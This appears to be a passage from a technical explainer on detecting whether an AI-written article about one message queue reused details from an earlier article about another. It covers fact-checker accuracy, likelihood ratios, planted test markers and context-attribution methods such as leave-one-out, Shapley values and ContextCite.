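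*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested checkers by adding more and more factual errors to correct answers to see whether the checkers' scores fell. A perfect checker would have a correlation of −1 between errors and scores. The correlation was −0.82 when a 12-billion-parameter model split the text and an entailment model checked the sentences, and −0.63 when a 4-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly. The paper concludes that direct judging was generally weaker, but these two results don't isolate the effect of the method because the models differed in size.

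### Accuracy on current benchmarks

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which *HalluGuard* (2025) describes as a collection of datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its test set contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. The score is *balanced accuracy*,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of supported claims accepted} + \text{share of unsupported claims rejected}\right),$$

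so a checker that accepts everything gets 50%.

In October 2025, *HalluGuard* reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, an open model. The best published score in November 2026 was 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for their own system, too small a difference to be meaningful. They have a commercial interest in the result and keep the system's code private, but they released its verdicts so others can verify the score.

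An improvement of about two points in a year is small, perhaps partly because some of the labels are wrong or debatable, which would limit how high any checker could score. On one of the 11 datasets, the leading systems all score about 60%. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of their method's apparent errors on a different benchmark and attributed 28 to incorrect or outdated labels. They attributed another five to confusing one entity with another, a mistake that would matter most with two similar queues.

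Access to the source affects a judge's accuracy much more than the choice of model does, so a more expensive model can't make up for leaving out the Birch document. Kumar and colleagues tested three judge models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. The judges' balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it.

### A correct total from wrong verdicts

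Suppose that a checker accepts 85% of the statements that the source supports and 10% of those that it doesn't. For the article with 40 statements, the expected number it accepts is

$$0.85 \times 16 + 0.10 \times 24 = 13.6 + 2.4 = 16.$$

This total is correct, but the source doesn't support about 2.4 of the 16 statements the checker accepted, and it does support about 2.4 of the statements the checker rejected. These errors cancel out in the total, but an editor who published all 16 accepted statements would still publish the unsupported ones.

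Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. In simpler notation, if the source supports a share $\theta$ of the statements and the checker accepts supported statements at rate $a$ and unsupported ones at rate $b$, the expected share it accepts is

$$p = a\theta + b(1-\theta).$$

The two kinds of mistake cancel out only when $\theta = b/(1-a+b)$. For this checker that is $0.10/0.25$, or 40%, so the correct total is a coincidence. The checker underestimates the share of supported statements when it is above 40% and overestimates it when it is below. If the source supported 80% of the statements, the checker would accept 70% on average, and if it supported 10%, the checker would accept 17.5%.

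When $a$ and $b$ are known, rearranging the formula corrects the share:

$$\theta = \frac{p-b}{a-b}.$$

The correction changes an observed 70% to $0.60/0.75 = 80\%$, but it doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when a checker barely separates good statements from bad ones. With $a$ at 55% and $b$ at 45%, one extra accepted statement out of 40 would raise the estimate by 25 percentage points.

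Someone has to estimate $a$ and $b$ by labelling statements by hand. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with a less accurate checker, it took about 200 labels to narrow the margin of error to five points either way. The correction is useful for estimating the quality of hundreds of articles, but for a single article it would be quicker to check all 40 statements by hand.

The same problem affects the table for the two documents. If the checker has the same two error rates for both documents, and its mistakes on one are independent of its mistakes on the other, the expected results are:

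| Group | True number | Number the checker reports | Reported statements that belong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 10 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Earlier article only | 12 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Both | 6 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Neither | 12 | 12.8 | 9.7 |

Every reported count is within one of the correct count, but about nine of the 40 statements are in the wrong group. The "both" group is the least reliable, because almost a third of its statements don't belong there. An editor can use the table to judge whether an article has a problem, but should read the passages before calling any particular statement recycled.

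Real checkers can match the imagined one on some material. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted 84.9% of supported claims and 9.2% of unsupported ones on RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote from supplied passages. Its average rates over all 11 datasets were worse, and those of the component model were more lenient still. This is what those averages would mean for the 40 statements when checked against the source:

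| Checker | Supported statements it accepts | Unsupported statements it accepts | Accepted out of 40 | Accepted but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined checker | 85% | 10% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 22.8% | 18.6 | 5.5 |
| Component model alone | 89.1% | 33.4% | 22.3 | 8.0 |

The component model would accept about a third of the recycled and invented statements. Its balanced accuracy is only 1.7 points lower than the full system's, so someone comparing headline scores could easily overlook the difference.

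### Numbers, versions, units and conditions

Most of the details that distinguish Birch from Alder are numbers. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) changed the numbers in true claims to make the claims false, then asked models to check them against the evidence. GPT-5.4 Pro judged 74.0% of the altered claims correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 73.9% correctly.

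These averages understate how well the models compare numbers. In about a fifth of the altered claims, Aarnes and Setty had replaced the digits with "#" symbols and counted the result as false, and the two models agreed in only 17% and 20% of cases. A claim with a hidden number is arguably incomplete rather than false. Without these claims, both models would score about 87% or 88%. They did better when the new number was random (90% and 92%) than when the researchers changed the value while switching between digits and words (86% for both). GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected 22% of the true, unaltered claims, so an editor can't assume that every number it flags is wrong.

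Training a checker on one kind of numerical error can make it worse at another. Aarnes and Setty trained a small Qwen3 model on altered claims, and its accuracy on them rose to 97.7%. They then tested it on pairs of evidence sentences that differed only in a number, so that one supported a claim and the other refuted it. The model classified both sentences correctly in 54% of pairs, down from 84% before the training. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a film having grossed more than $25 million, apparently because the figures were close. Technical documents often contain limits such as "at least three servers" and "up to 4 MB", where a close figure isn't enough. Training on both kinds of example raised accuracy above 98% on each test.

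Other checkers are too strict about numbers. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) reports that its judge, Llama 3.3, often marked claims false because of rounding until the instructions were changed to allow small differences. A simple rule for comparing numbers may not help. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, such a rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. That was about 0.5% of each kind, so over the whole test the rule did no better than rejecting claims at random.

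How much difference to allow between two numbers depends on what they represent. Rounding 1,198,400 messages a second to 1.2 million is usually harmless. Versions 4.1 and 4.10 are equal as decimals but can be different releases. A limit of 4 MB is 4,000,000 bytes, whereas 4 MiB is 4,194,304 bytes, so a message between those sizes would exceed only the 4 MB limit.

Details such as versions and conditions are worth checking individually, as numbers are. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in text about code, tool output and documents, lists wrong files, counts, versions and statuses as typical mistakes. A checker for car software in *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026) separately flags unsupported numbers, named items, control actions and operating conditions. An editor could similarly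 record the value, unit, version and condition of each statement for Birch in separate columns. Then a statement with the right number but the wrong condition wouldn't pass just because most of its words match.

### Testing the checker first

A benchmark score may not predict how a checker will perform on articles about message queues. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which measures how factually accurate models' answers are, compared several judges and sets of instructions on 320 private examples before choosing which to use. A publisher could run a smaller comparison on its own articles.

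An easy way to produce false statements is to change a number by rule. For example, "Birch keeps messages for 24 hours" can become "Birch keeps messages for 30 hours", which a good checker should reject. The placeholder check needs a test too. The editor could take statements from the Alder article, change the name to Birch, and count how many the checker matches to the original.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) shows why a rule is safer than asking a model to invent wrong answers. In Ballı's experiment, a setting meant for one-word verdicts had cut the invented answers to a few words. This made one judge seem 32 percentage points less accurate in Turkish than in English, and the gap persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500. Only reading the answers revealed the fault. When Ballı instead changed numbers by rule in 50 sentences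 and deliberately left 20 unchanged, a simple comparison of the old and new text found all 20. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 of the raw test items before calculating any statistics.

### Tracing sentences with TROVE

A verdict of "supported" doesn't show how a statement relates to its source. TROVE requires a model to find the source sentences behind each sentence of a text and to label the relation with each of them:

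- *Quotation*: the sentence copies all or part of the source sentence.
- *Compression*: it paraphrases or summarises.
- *Inference*: it follows from the source sentence, or expands or generalises it.
- *Other*: it has some different relation to the source, such as negation.

These labels would help with the 1.2 million figure if the model had calculated it from the number of partitions and the speed of one partition. A correct trace would link the figure to the two sentences that give those numbers and label the relation as inference, so the editor could judge whether the calculation was valid.

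Zhu and colleagues took English and Chinese texts from existing collections of summaries and answers. GPT-4o proposed sources and labels for 5,199 sentences, and eight graduate students corrected them over about 510 hours. The researchers then tested 11 models and scored each with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers it finds. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall score, 51.2 out of 100. It scored 9.6 without a preliminary search to narrow down the candidate sentences.

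The overall score combines two tasks of different difficulty. Gemini scored about 64 for finding the source sentences but only about 39 when it also had to classify the relation. GPT-4o labelled 311 of 672 inferences as compression, which would hide the kind of derived figure an editor needs to examine. People find these labels hard too. The students' agreement on the relations was between 0.49 and 0.62, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

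TROVE's texts also contain no hallucinations, the cases that matter most in a suspect article. Its results therefore don't show whether a model would correctly report that the 1.2 million figure has no source or would attach it to the nearest sentence about performance. If someone used the method on both queue documents, a trace to the Alder article would identify a matching sentence but wouldn't prove that the statement came from it. Traces labeled "quotation" would deserve attention first, because copied wording is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared figure.

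## When do shared words, details or errors show recycling?

A match between the Birch article and the Alder article can be a coincidence. Two articles about message queues will share many words, and probably some figures, even if different people wrote them years apart. A match is stronger evidence of recycling if it would rarely appear in articles that had nothing to do with Alder.

### Measuring shared wording

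The simplest measures are based on words that appear in the same order in both texts. *Word-sequence overlap* is the fraction of the new text's word sequences of a set length, such as three words, that also occur in the older text. The *longest shared passage* is the longest unbroken run of words that both texts contain.

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, added two measures to study how news summaries borrow from the articles they summarise. Software reads the new text from the beginning. At each word, it looks for the longest sequence starting there that also occurs in the older text, marks that sequence as a fragment, and continues after it. If the new text has $|S|$ words and each fragment $f$ has $|f|$ words, then

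$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f|^2.$$

Coverage is the share of words that belong to a fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, counting zero for words outside any fragment. Long copied passages therefore raise density sharply. In an example from Grusky and colleagues, a ten-word summary contains fragments of three and four words. Its coverage is 7/10, or 0.7, and its density is (9 + 16)/10, or 2.5. The researchers wanted both measures because a writer can rearrange an article's words to say something the article doesn't.

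Suppose the Alder article contains the sentence "Alder rejects any message larger than 4 MB and returns an error to the sender". The table compares it with three sentences that might appear in the Birch article.

| Sentence about Birch | Three-word overlap | Longest shared passage | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch rejects any message larger than 4 MB and logs the failure | 60% | 8 words | 0.75 | 5.4 |
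| Birch rejects any message larger than 8 MB and logs the failure | 30% | 5 words | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| Birch's ceiling for a single payload is four megabytes | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the fragments are the eight words from "rejects" to "and", plus the single word "the". The middle sentence shares much of Alder's wording but has a different limit. The bottom sentence has Alder's limit but scores zero on every measure, so an editor who looked only at wording would miss the shared limit.

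High scores can also be misleading. According to *PeerSum* (2022), a collection of peer-review summaries, a high density may only mean that the writer reused a long technical term.

High coverage of the Birch document is also generally reassuring, whereas high coverage of the Alder article is a reason for suspicion. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, calculated coverage and density for six models' answers to 839 questions, using the passages supplied with each question. Models that copied more hallucinated less. The comparison covers only six models, which differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that copying made the answers more accurate. Because wording that Birch and Alder share raises the scores for both, an editor should exclude it before measuring the overlap with Alder.

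### Paraphrase and standard phrases

Language models paraphrase easily, so copied wording is less useful as evidence than it once was. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), which describes a set of text analysis competitions, says that finding the exact boundaries of a plagiarised paragraph means less when the plagiarist can paraphrase heavily.

Some of the vocabulary survives. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026), four language models each blended two to four scientific papers into a new one, and competitors tried to find the original papers among 100,000 articles. BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare words more weight, put 58% of the originals in its top ten results. A method that compared numerical representations of meaning put 45% there. The winning team combined both approaches, searched with one sentence at a time,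 and found 85%.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues think BM25 did well because specialised terms often remain after heavy paraphrasing. Comparing meanings can work better on other tasks. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025) describes the previous year's competition, in which the task was to match paraphrased paragraphs with their originals. The same meaning-based method beat every entry in that competition.

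The 2026 figures probably overstate how much of the source material survives, because the organisers chose 200 generated papers that still had recoverable traces of their sources. Even so, there was one paper whose sources no method found. It discussed digital health and mental well-being, although the model had received papers on turning stories into videos and on computer vision. A document can therefore be in the context without leaving a visible trace in the text.

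The organisers also tried searching by numbers alone, because models rarely change numbers when they paraphrase. Only 17% of the originals appeared in the top ten results. One likely reason is that many of the 100,000 articles contain the same numbers. The editor has far fewer documents to compare, but a bare "4" is still poor evidence of recycling, and a shared detail such as "a maximum message size of 4 MB" is better.

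Zhu and colleagues also found that shared rare words were more useful than long shared strings for tracing sources. In their tracing task, BM25, which gives more weight to rare words, found 79% of the true source sentences when used alone, compared with 63% for the longest shared passage.

Long matches can also be stock phrases. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, searched web text for strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in models' answers to ordinary requests. Some matches were distinctive, such as part of a sentence about the frequency of microwaves found on only a handful of web pages. Many others were phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Explanatory writing had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and in encyclopedia articles an average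 of over 27% of the text matched. An article about a message queue is also explanatory, so it will probably share sentences such as "the leader replicates each entry to its followers" with many articles the model never saw in the session.

### Rare details and shared errors

Scholars who edit ancient and medieval texts face a similar problem when they try to work out how the handwritten copies of a work are related. The University of Helsinki's *Common errors method* explains that two copies with the same correct wording need not be closely related, because the common ancestor of all the copies already had that wording. Shared mistakes are more informative. The philologist Paul Maas called the useful ones indicative errors. He compared them to index fossils, which are characteristic of a particular period in the earth's history, in a passage quoted in the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing's *error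 (indicative)*.

The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example from three manuscripts of a commentary by Thomas Aquinas. One has *omnia* ("all"), which the passage requires, and the other two have *divina* ("divine"). If other differences show that neither of those two derives from the other, both must go back to a lost copy that had the mistake. A shared error can point to a common source instead of direct copying. The Alder and Birch articles might share an error because the model took it from a glossary that was in its context both times.

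Some mistakes are too easy to make to be useful as evidence of copying. According to the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, a good indicative error is one that several copyists would be unlikely to make independently and that a later copyist could not easily correct. Scholars find this hard to judge, and some weight errors differently instead of sorting them into useful and useless.

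Courts have also treated shared errors as evidence of copying. EGW Writings' *Evidence of Copyright Infringement/Piracy*, a legal memorandum, quotes a 1906 decision that called copied errors "one of the surest tests of copying". According to the memorandum, shared errors may not establish infringement. Infringement is a separate question from whether someone copied.

A shared arbitrary choice can be as strong a sign of copying as a shared error. *George T. Bisel Co. v. Welsh* concerned two compilations of statutes. The older one usually cited the page on which an amending act began, but in 39 places it cited the page of the amending clause instead, for no reason anyone could give. The later compilation had exactly the same page citations, and the court found this hard to explain except by copying.

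Shared errors are stronger evidence of recycling than shared correct details because there are fewer ways to arrive at the same error. The model could get a correct fact about Raft from the Birch document, the Alder article or its training. The paper that introduced Raft appeared in 2014. If the Alder and Birch articles both wrongly gave 2012, coincidence would be a much less plausible explanation than if both gave 2014.

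The comparison with manuscripts is imperfect because the same model may have written both articles. If something in its weights led it to write 2012 in the Alder article, it could make the same mistake again without that article in the context. A misprint in a specification that a person wrote is better evidence of recycling, because the model is less likely to produce it independently.

### Likelihood ratios

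A *likelihood ratio* expresses how strongly a detail supports one explanation over another. For a detail $d$ and contamination of any kind from the Alder article,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(d \mid \text{contaminated})}{P(d \mid \text{not contaminated})}.$$

Multiplying the odds of contamination before seeing the detail (the *prior odds*) by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose a 4 MB limit would appear in 50% of contaminated articles and 4% of comparable uncontaminated ones. Finding the limit in an article then multiplies the odds of contamination by 50/4, or 12.5. If the editor first put those odds at 1 to 4, they are now 12.5 to 4, or about 3 to 1.

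The same calculation works with counts. Out of 100 such articles, 20 would be contaminated and 80 would not. The 4 MB limit would appear in 10 of the 20 and in about 3 of the 80. So about 10 of the 13 articles that mention the limit would be contaminated, or 76%.

These rates are invented, but they show how much the probability of contamination depends on the starting odds. If only one article in 100 were contaminated, the same ratio would raise that probability to just 11%. So even if only 4% of clean articles have this limit, an article that has it isn't necessarily 96% likely to be contaminated.

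"Birch uses Raft" has a ratio near 1 because the statement is in the Birch document, and almost any article based on that document will include it, whether or not the model also drew on Alder. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 4.

A shared error can have a high likelihood ratio even if the model seldom carries it over. If the wrong date for Raft appeared in 20% of contaminated articles and 0.1% of others, the ratio would be 200, and finding the error would raise the odds of contamination from 1:4 to 50:1.

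A missing detail is also evidence, though usually weaker. If the Birch article did not mention the 4 MB limit, the ratio would be 50/96, or about 0.52, and the probability of contamination would fall from 20% to about 12%.

### Several details from one paragraph

Suppose one paragraph of the Alder article gives a 4 MB message limit, a maximum of 500 topics and a 30-second timeout, and all three appear in the Birch article. Their ratios can be multiplied only if the details are independent among contaminated articles and also among uncontaminated ones. If they are, and each has a ratio of 12.5, the combined ratio is almost 2,000.

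The three values may not be independent. Both products might use the default settings of the same well-known software, so any clean article with one of the values would also have the other two. All three would then appear together in 4% of clean articles. If the model copies the paragraph either whole or not at all, they would appear together in 50% of contaminated ones. The combined ratio would still be 12.5, so the second and third values would add no evidence.

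For two details $a$ and $b$, the correct calculation is

$$\frac{P(a \mid \text{contaminated})}{P(a \mid \text{not})} \times \frac{P(b \mid a, \text{contaminated})}{P(b \mid a, \text{not})}.$$

If the model always copies both, and a quarter of the clean articles with the first detail also have the second, the second detail multiplies the ratio by 4 instead of 12.5. But if clean articles almost never combine the two values, finding both is stronger evidence than you would get by multiplying the separate ratios.

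Similarly, if both compilers in the Bisel case had followed a rule that determined which page to cite, their 39 matching page citations would have been little stronger evidence than a single match. The matches counted for more because nobody could identify such a rule.

The three details come from one paragraph, so the model may have copied them all at once. Even strong combined evidence that it copied them doesn't show that it also took the rest of the article from Alder.

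### Control documents

An editor can interpret an overlap score by comparing it with scores for articles the model did not see in the session. Suppose 12% of the three-word sequences in the Birch article also occur in the Alder article. The editor can calculate the same score for 19 such control articles, each about another queue. If their scores range from 5% to 13%, Alder's 12% is unremarkable. If Alder scores higher than all 19, coincidence is a weaker explanation, since an article no different from the controls would have the highest of the 20 scores only 5% of the time.

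The controls should resemble the Alder article in subject, length and template. A longer document has more sequences to match, and one from another publisher won't have the same standard headings. If the controls differ in these ways, the Alder article may score highest for reasons other than copying.

Aerni and colleagues used several controls to separate memorised text from chance overlap. They compared the models' answers with what people had written for the same tasks, and discounted wording that a model could have copied from the prompt. They also had models write news articles about events from before and after their training data ended. Overlap with web text was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that some of it came from memorisation and not just from the usual phrases of news writing.

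Controls also need to be checked for copied text. The film reviews written by people had a surprisingly high average overlap with the web, so Aerni and colleagues looked at the 135 reviews in which at least 80% of the text matched. Of these, 122 contained text copied from older reviews on the same site or from other websites. An editor's control documents could likewise include one that borrowed from Alder's documentation.

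The editor can estimate the 4% in the likelihood ratio with a different kind of control, articles about other queues that the same model wrote without the Alder article in its context. Suppose the editor has 25 of these and one gives a 4 MB limit, which is a rate of 4%. With so few articles, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 20%. If the rate for contaminated articles is 50%, the ratio could be from 2.5 to about 500. A ratio of 2.5 would raise the odds of 1 to 4 only to 5 to 8, and contamination would still be less likely than not.

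### Planted markers

An editor can also test whether a system carries content from one article to the next by planting markers, or harmless invented details, in a test document. For example, the editor could make a copy of the Alder specification with a maximum message size of 4.37 MB and a clean-up process called the "Fernwick sweep". The editor would then have the system write the Alder article and then the Birch article in its usual way, and look for these details in the Birch article.

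A good marker is unusual enough to recognise but ordinary enough for the model to use. The message size is useful because the Birch document doesn't give it. If the editor picks the size at random from the 400 values between 1.00 and 4.99 MB, a model that has never seen the number has at most a 1 in 400 chance of writing it, whichever sizes it tends to invent. But the model might round 4.37 to 4.4, or leave out the Fernwick sweep because the sweep obviously belongs to Alder, so using several markers of different kinds is safer.

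If 4.37 MB appears in the Birch article, the figure almost certainly came from the test document. The test doesn't show whether it arrived through the conversation, a summary, a saved note or the wrong file, though putting a different marker in each place would help. The test also doesn't prove that the 4 MB limit in the original Birch article came from Alder, but it does show that the system can carry over such a detail, which is a reason to start with higher odds of contamination.

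A missing marker is weaker evidence. If the system carried markers over in 20% of runs, ten runs would still show none about 11% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 10% with reasonable confidence would take about 30 runs without a marker. Even then, the result would apply only to those markers and that set-up, and an earlier article can influence a later one without passing on any recognisable detail.

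Researchers also plant markers to find out whether a model's *training* data included a particular text. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes adding documents about invented facts, such as "Heritage Pie is from Argentina", and later asking the model about them. The method chooses each fact at random from a list of plausible alternatives and uses a statistical test to check whether the model has memorised it.

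A marker in training data can easily go undetected. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. For longer passages repeated many times, their test could distinguish a passage the model had trained on from one it hadn't about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A document in the context should be easier to test because the model receives its full text while writing, and a single mention may be enough.

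The editor should keep the altered specification away from real users and delete it after the test. Someone who believed the 4.37 MB figure could configure a queue wrongly. If the figure spread to other documents, finding it in an article would no longer show where the article got it.

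## How can one test which document caused a statement?

A planted marker shows whether a system *can* carry details from one article to the next. To find out what caused the claim of a 4 MB limit in this Birch article, an editor has to change the context and see whether the model becomes less likely to make the claim. The editor can keep the finished article and measure how probable its words are when the Alder article is missing from the context. The editor can also have the model write the Birch article again many times, with and without the Alder article, and count how often the claim appears.

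Both tests start from the context the model originally received. An editor who rebuilds it from memory may leave out a system instruction or a saved note, and the results would then apply to a different context.

### Scoring the same statement again

A language model can assign a probability to text that already exists. Software gives it the context, the request and the article up to the statement, then multiplies the probabilities of the statement's tokens. Even a natural sentence has a tiny probability, so it is easier to work with the logarithm:

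$$v = \log p(\text{statement} \mid \text{context}, \text{request}, \text{article so far}).$$

A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and each step of 1 below that divides the probability by about 2.7. Suppose the words "4 MB" in "Birch limits messages to 4 MB" get these scores:

| Context | Log-probability | Probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both documents | −2 | 13.5% | |
| Without the Alder article | −9 | 0.012% | 7 |
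| Without the Birch document | −2 | 13.5% | 0 |

Removing the Alder article makes "4 MB" about 1,100 times less likely, while removing the Birch document makes no difference. This is strong evidence that the Alder article contributed the limit and the Birch document did not.

The drop in the last column is the *leave-one-out* score. For a document $d$ and a statement $s$ written in context $C$,

$$\text{LOO}(d) = \log p(s \mid C) - \log p(s \mid C \text{ without } d).$$

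The score is negative if the document made the statement less likely. If the Birch document had given a limit of 1 MB, for example, removing it would probably make "4 MB" more likely. There is no standard threshold for a large drop. In one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability by a factor of at least two (about 0.7 in the logarithm).

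The result depends on which words the editor scores. Scoring only "4 MB" tests where the value came from, given that the article has begun to state a limit. Scoring the whole sentence also tests whether the model would have mentioned a limit, but the phrasing then also affects the result.

Text already in the article can also hide a document's influence. If the introduction to the Birch article mentions 4 MB, the model can copy the figure from there, and removing the Alder article may barely affect a later mention, so the editor should score the first mention. Similarly, if the model took the heading "Maximum message size" from the Alder article, that heading is still in place when the software scores the figure below it, so the test misses this part of Alder's influence.

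### When either document would be enough

Both documents state that their product uses Raft. Suppose "Birch uses Raft" scores −2 with either or both documents and −8 with neither. Removing one document doesn't change the score because the other is still there, so leave-one-out gives each of them 0. An editor who used only this test might conclude that neither document mattered, although together they raise the score by 6.

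*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the combined effect among the documents. Imagine adding the documents to an empty context one at a time and recording how much each one changes the score. The Shapley value of a document is its average change over every possible order. If $D$ is the set of all $n$ documents and $v(R)$ is the score when the context contains only the documents in $R$, then

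$$\phi(d) = \sum_{R \subseteq D \setminus \{d\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(R \cup \{d\}) - v(R)\bigr].$$

Two documents can be added in only two orders. If the Birch document is added first, it raises the score by 6, from −8 to −2, and the Alder article then adds nothing. If the Alder article is added first, it raises the score by the same 6. Each document's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 3, and the two values add up to the whole effect.

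Shapley values divide the credit equally here because the scores are symmetrical, and they would do so whichever document the model had read. The equal split therefore doesn't mean the model took half of the statement from each document, as it may have read "Raft" in only one of them. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Fact, Many Places* that if two passages state the same fact, masking one, the other or both cannot reveal which one the model used.

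Shapley values can also be the same in opposite situations. Suppose the article states that Birch keeps messages for a third as long as Alder. The model needs both documents to work this out, so the score might be −2 with both and −8 with only one or neither. Each document again gets a Shapley value of 3. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes another simple method, which gives the model one text at a time. The table compares the three methods and shows the last one's result as a rise over the score with neither document.

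| | "Birch uses Raft" | "a third as long as Alder" |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both documents | −2 | −2 |
| Score with only the Birch document | −2 | −8 |
| Score with only the Alder article | −2 | −8 |
| Score with neither | −8 | −8 |
| Leave-one-out, each document | 0 | 6 |
| One text at a time, each document | 6 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each document | 3 | 3 |

With only two documents, the editor can calculate all four scores and read them directly. If the score is still high with neither document, as it might be for the sentence about majority votes, the model could have written the statement from its training.

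### ContextCite's random removals

The number of combinations doubles with every document or sentence. Twenty sentences have more than a million combinations, so nobody could score them all for a long article. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, scores a small random sample and fits a simple model to the results. It has five steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
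2. Make a new version of the context by keeping or deleting each source at random, with equal probability. Repeat this to get, for example, 32 versions.
3. Calculate the probability $p$ of the original statement with each version.
4. Convert each probability to $y = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts $y$ from which sources are present. The weight of each source is its attribution score.

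Apart from constants, the fifth step finds the baseline $b$ and the weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j} \Bigl(y_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if version $j$ contains source $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The first part measures the prediction errors. The second, a penalty known as LASSO, sets most of the weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because usually only a few sentences affect a given statement. It also makes it possible to estimate more weights than there are versions. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

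Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They removed the highest-scoring sources and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. Using 32 versions of the context, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention, similarity of meaning and the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input. The attention-based method came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi, so it is not a dependable substitute for removing text.

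ContextCite's scores can also help check facts. Llama-3-8B judged its own answers more accurately when it received only the sources that ContextCite had ranked highest than when it received the whole context. The reasoning is that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that caused it don't support it. The 4 MB limit is an example, because a sentence about Alder caused it.

A linear model assumes that the effects of the sources add up, but they don't for the statement "Birch uses Raft". Fitting one to all four scores for that statement, without the penalty, gives each document a weight of about 3.1, close to its Shapley value. But the model's predictions are wrong by about 1.5 for all four contexts. It predicts that adding the second document will raise the score as much as adding the first, but the second adds nothing. Large errors of this kind are a sign that sources duplicate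 or depend on each other, which an editor who looked only at the weights would miss.

### Finding the sentence in a long context

Often the editor already suspects the Alder article and needs only a few scores. Other cases require a search, for instance when an agent has read 200 files or when the editor wants to know which sentence caused the claim. Leave-one-out requires one pass through the model for each source, plus one for the full context.

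#### AttriBoT

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce the computation that leave-one-out needs. The first is to store and reuse the model's calculations for the text before the removed source, since that text hasn't changed. This saves about half of the work in theory, and made the paper's tests about 1.6 times faster.

The second is to remove whole paragraphs before trying single sentences. Suppose the Alder article has ten paragraphs of six sentences each. Testing every sentence takes 61 passes. Testing the paragraphs, keeping the two with the largest effects and then testing their 12 sentences takes 24 passes, about half of them on a much shorter text. The shortcut works if the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. On Hotpot QA, a set of questions that require facts from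 several passages, these two values had a correlation of 0.97.

The third is to score the large model's text with a smaller model. For answers by the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, scores from a related 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with the large model's own scores, and those from a related 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. A small model can also make a first selection of sources. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept only ten sources, it retained 85% of those with exceptionally large effects on the large model.

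Together these methods can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that attributing a response can then take about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. But AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores, so it will normally give "Birch uses Raft" two scores near zero too.

#### TracLLM

TracLLM searches for the few texts that contributed most to a statement, and is designed to handle texts that duplicate or depend on each other. The user chooses how many texts to find, such as five. The method divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the best five, splits each of them in half and repeats until every group contains a single text. With 200 passages, it would start with eight groups of 25, finish after six rounds and score at most 58 groups. Estimating Shapley values from 20 random orders would then take about 1,160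 score calculations, compared with about 4,000 if the 200 passages were scored separately.

Wang and colleagues made two further changes. They average only the largest 20% of a text's contributions across the random orders, because a text that completes a chain of reasoning has little effect when it comes first. They also calculate scores in three ways (leave-one-out, one text at a time and Shapley values) and use the highest. These changes help find the right texts, but unlike Shapley values, the resulting scores don't add up to the total effect.

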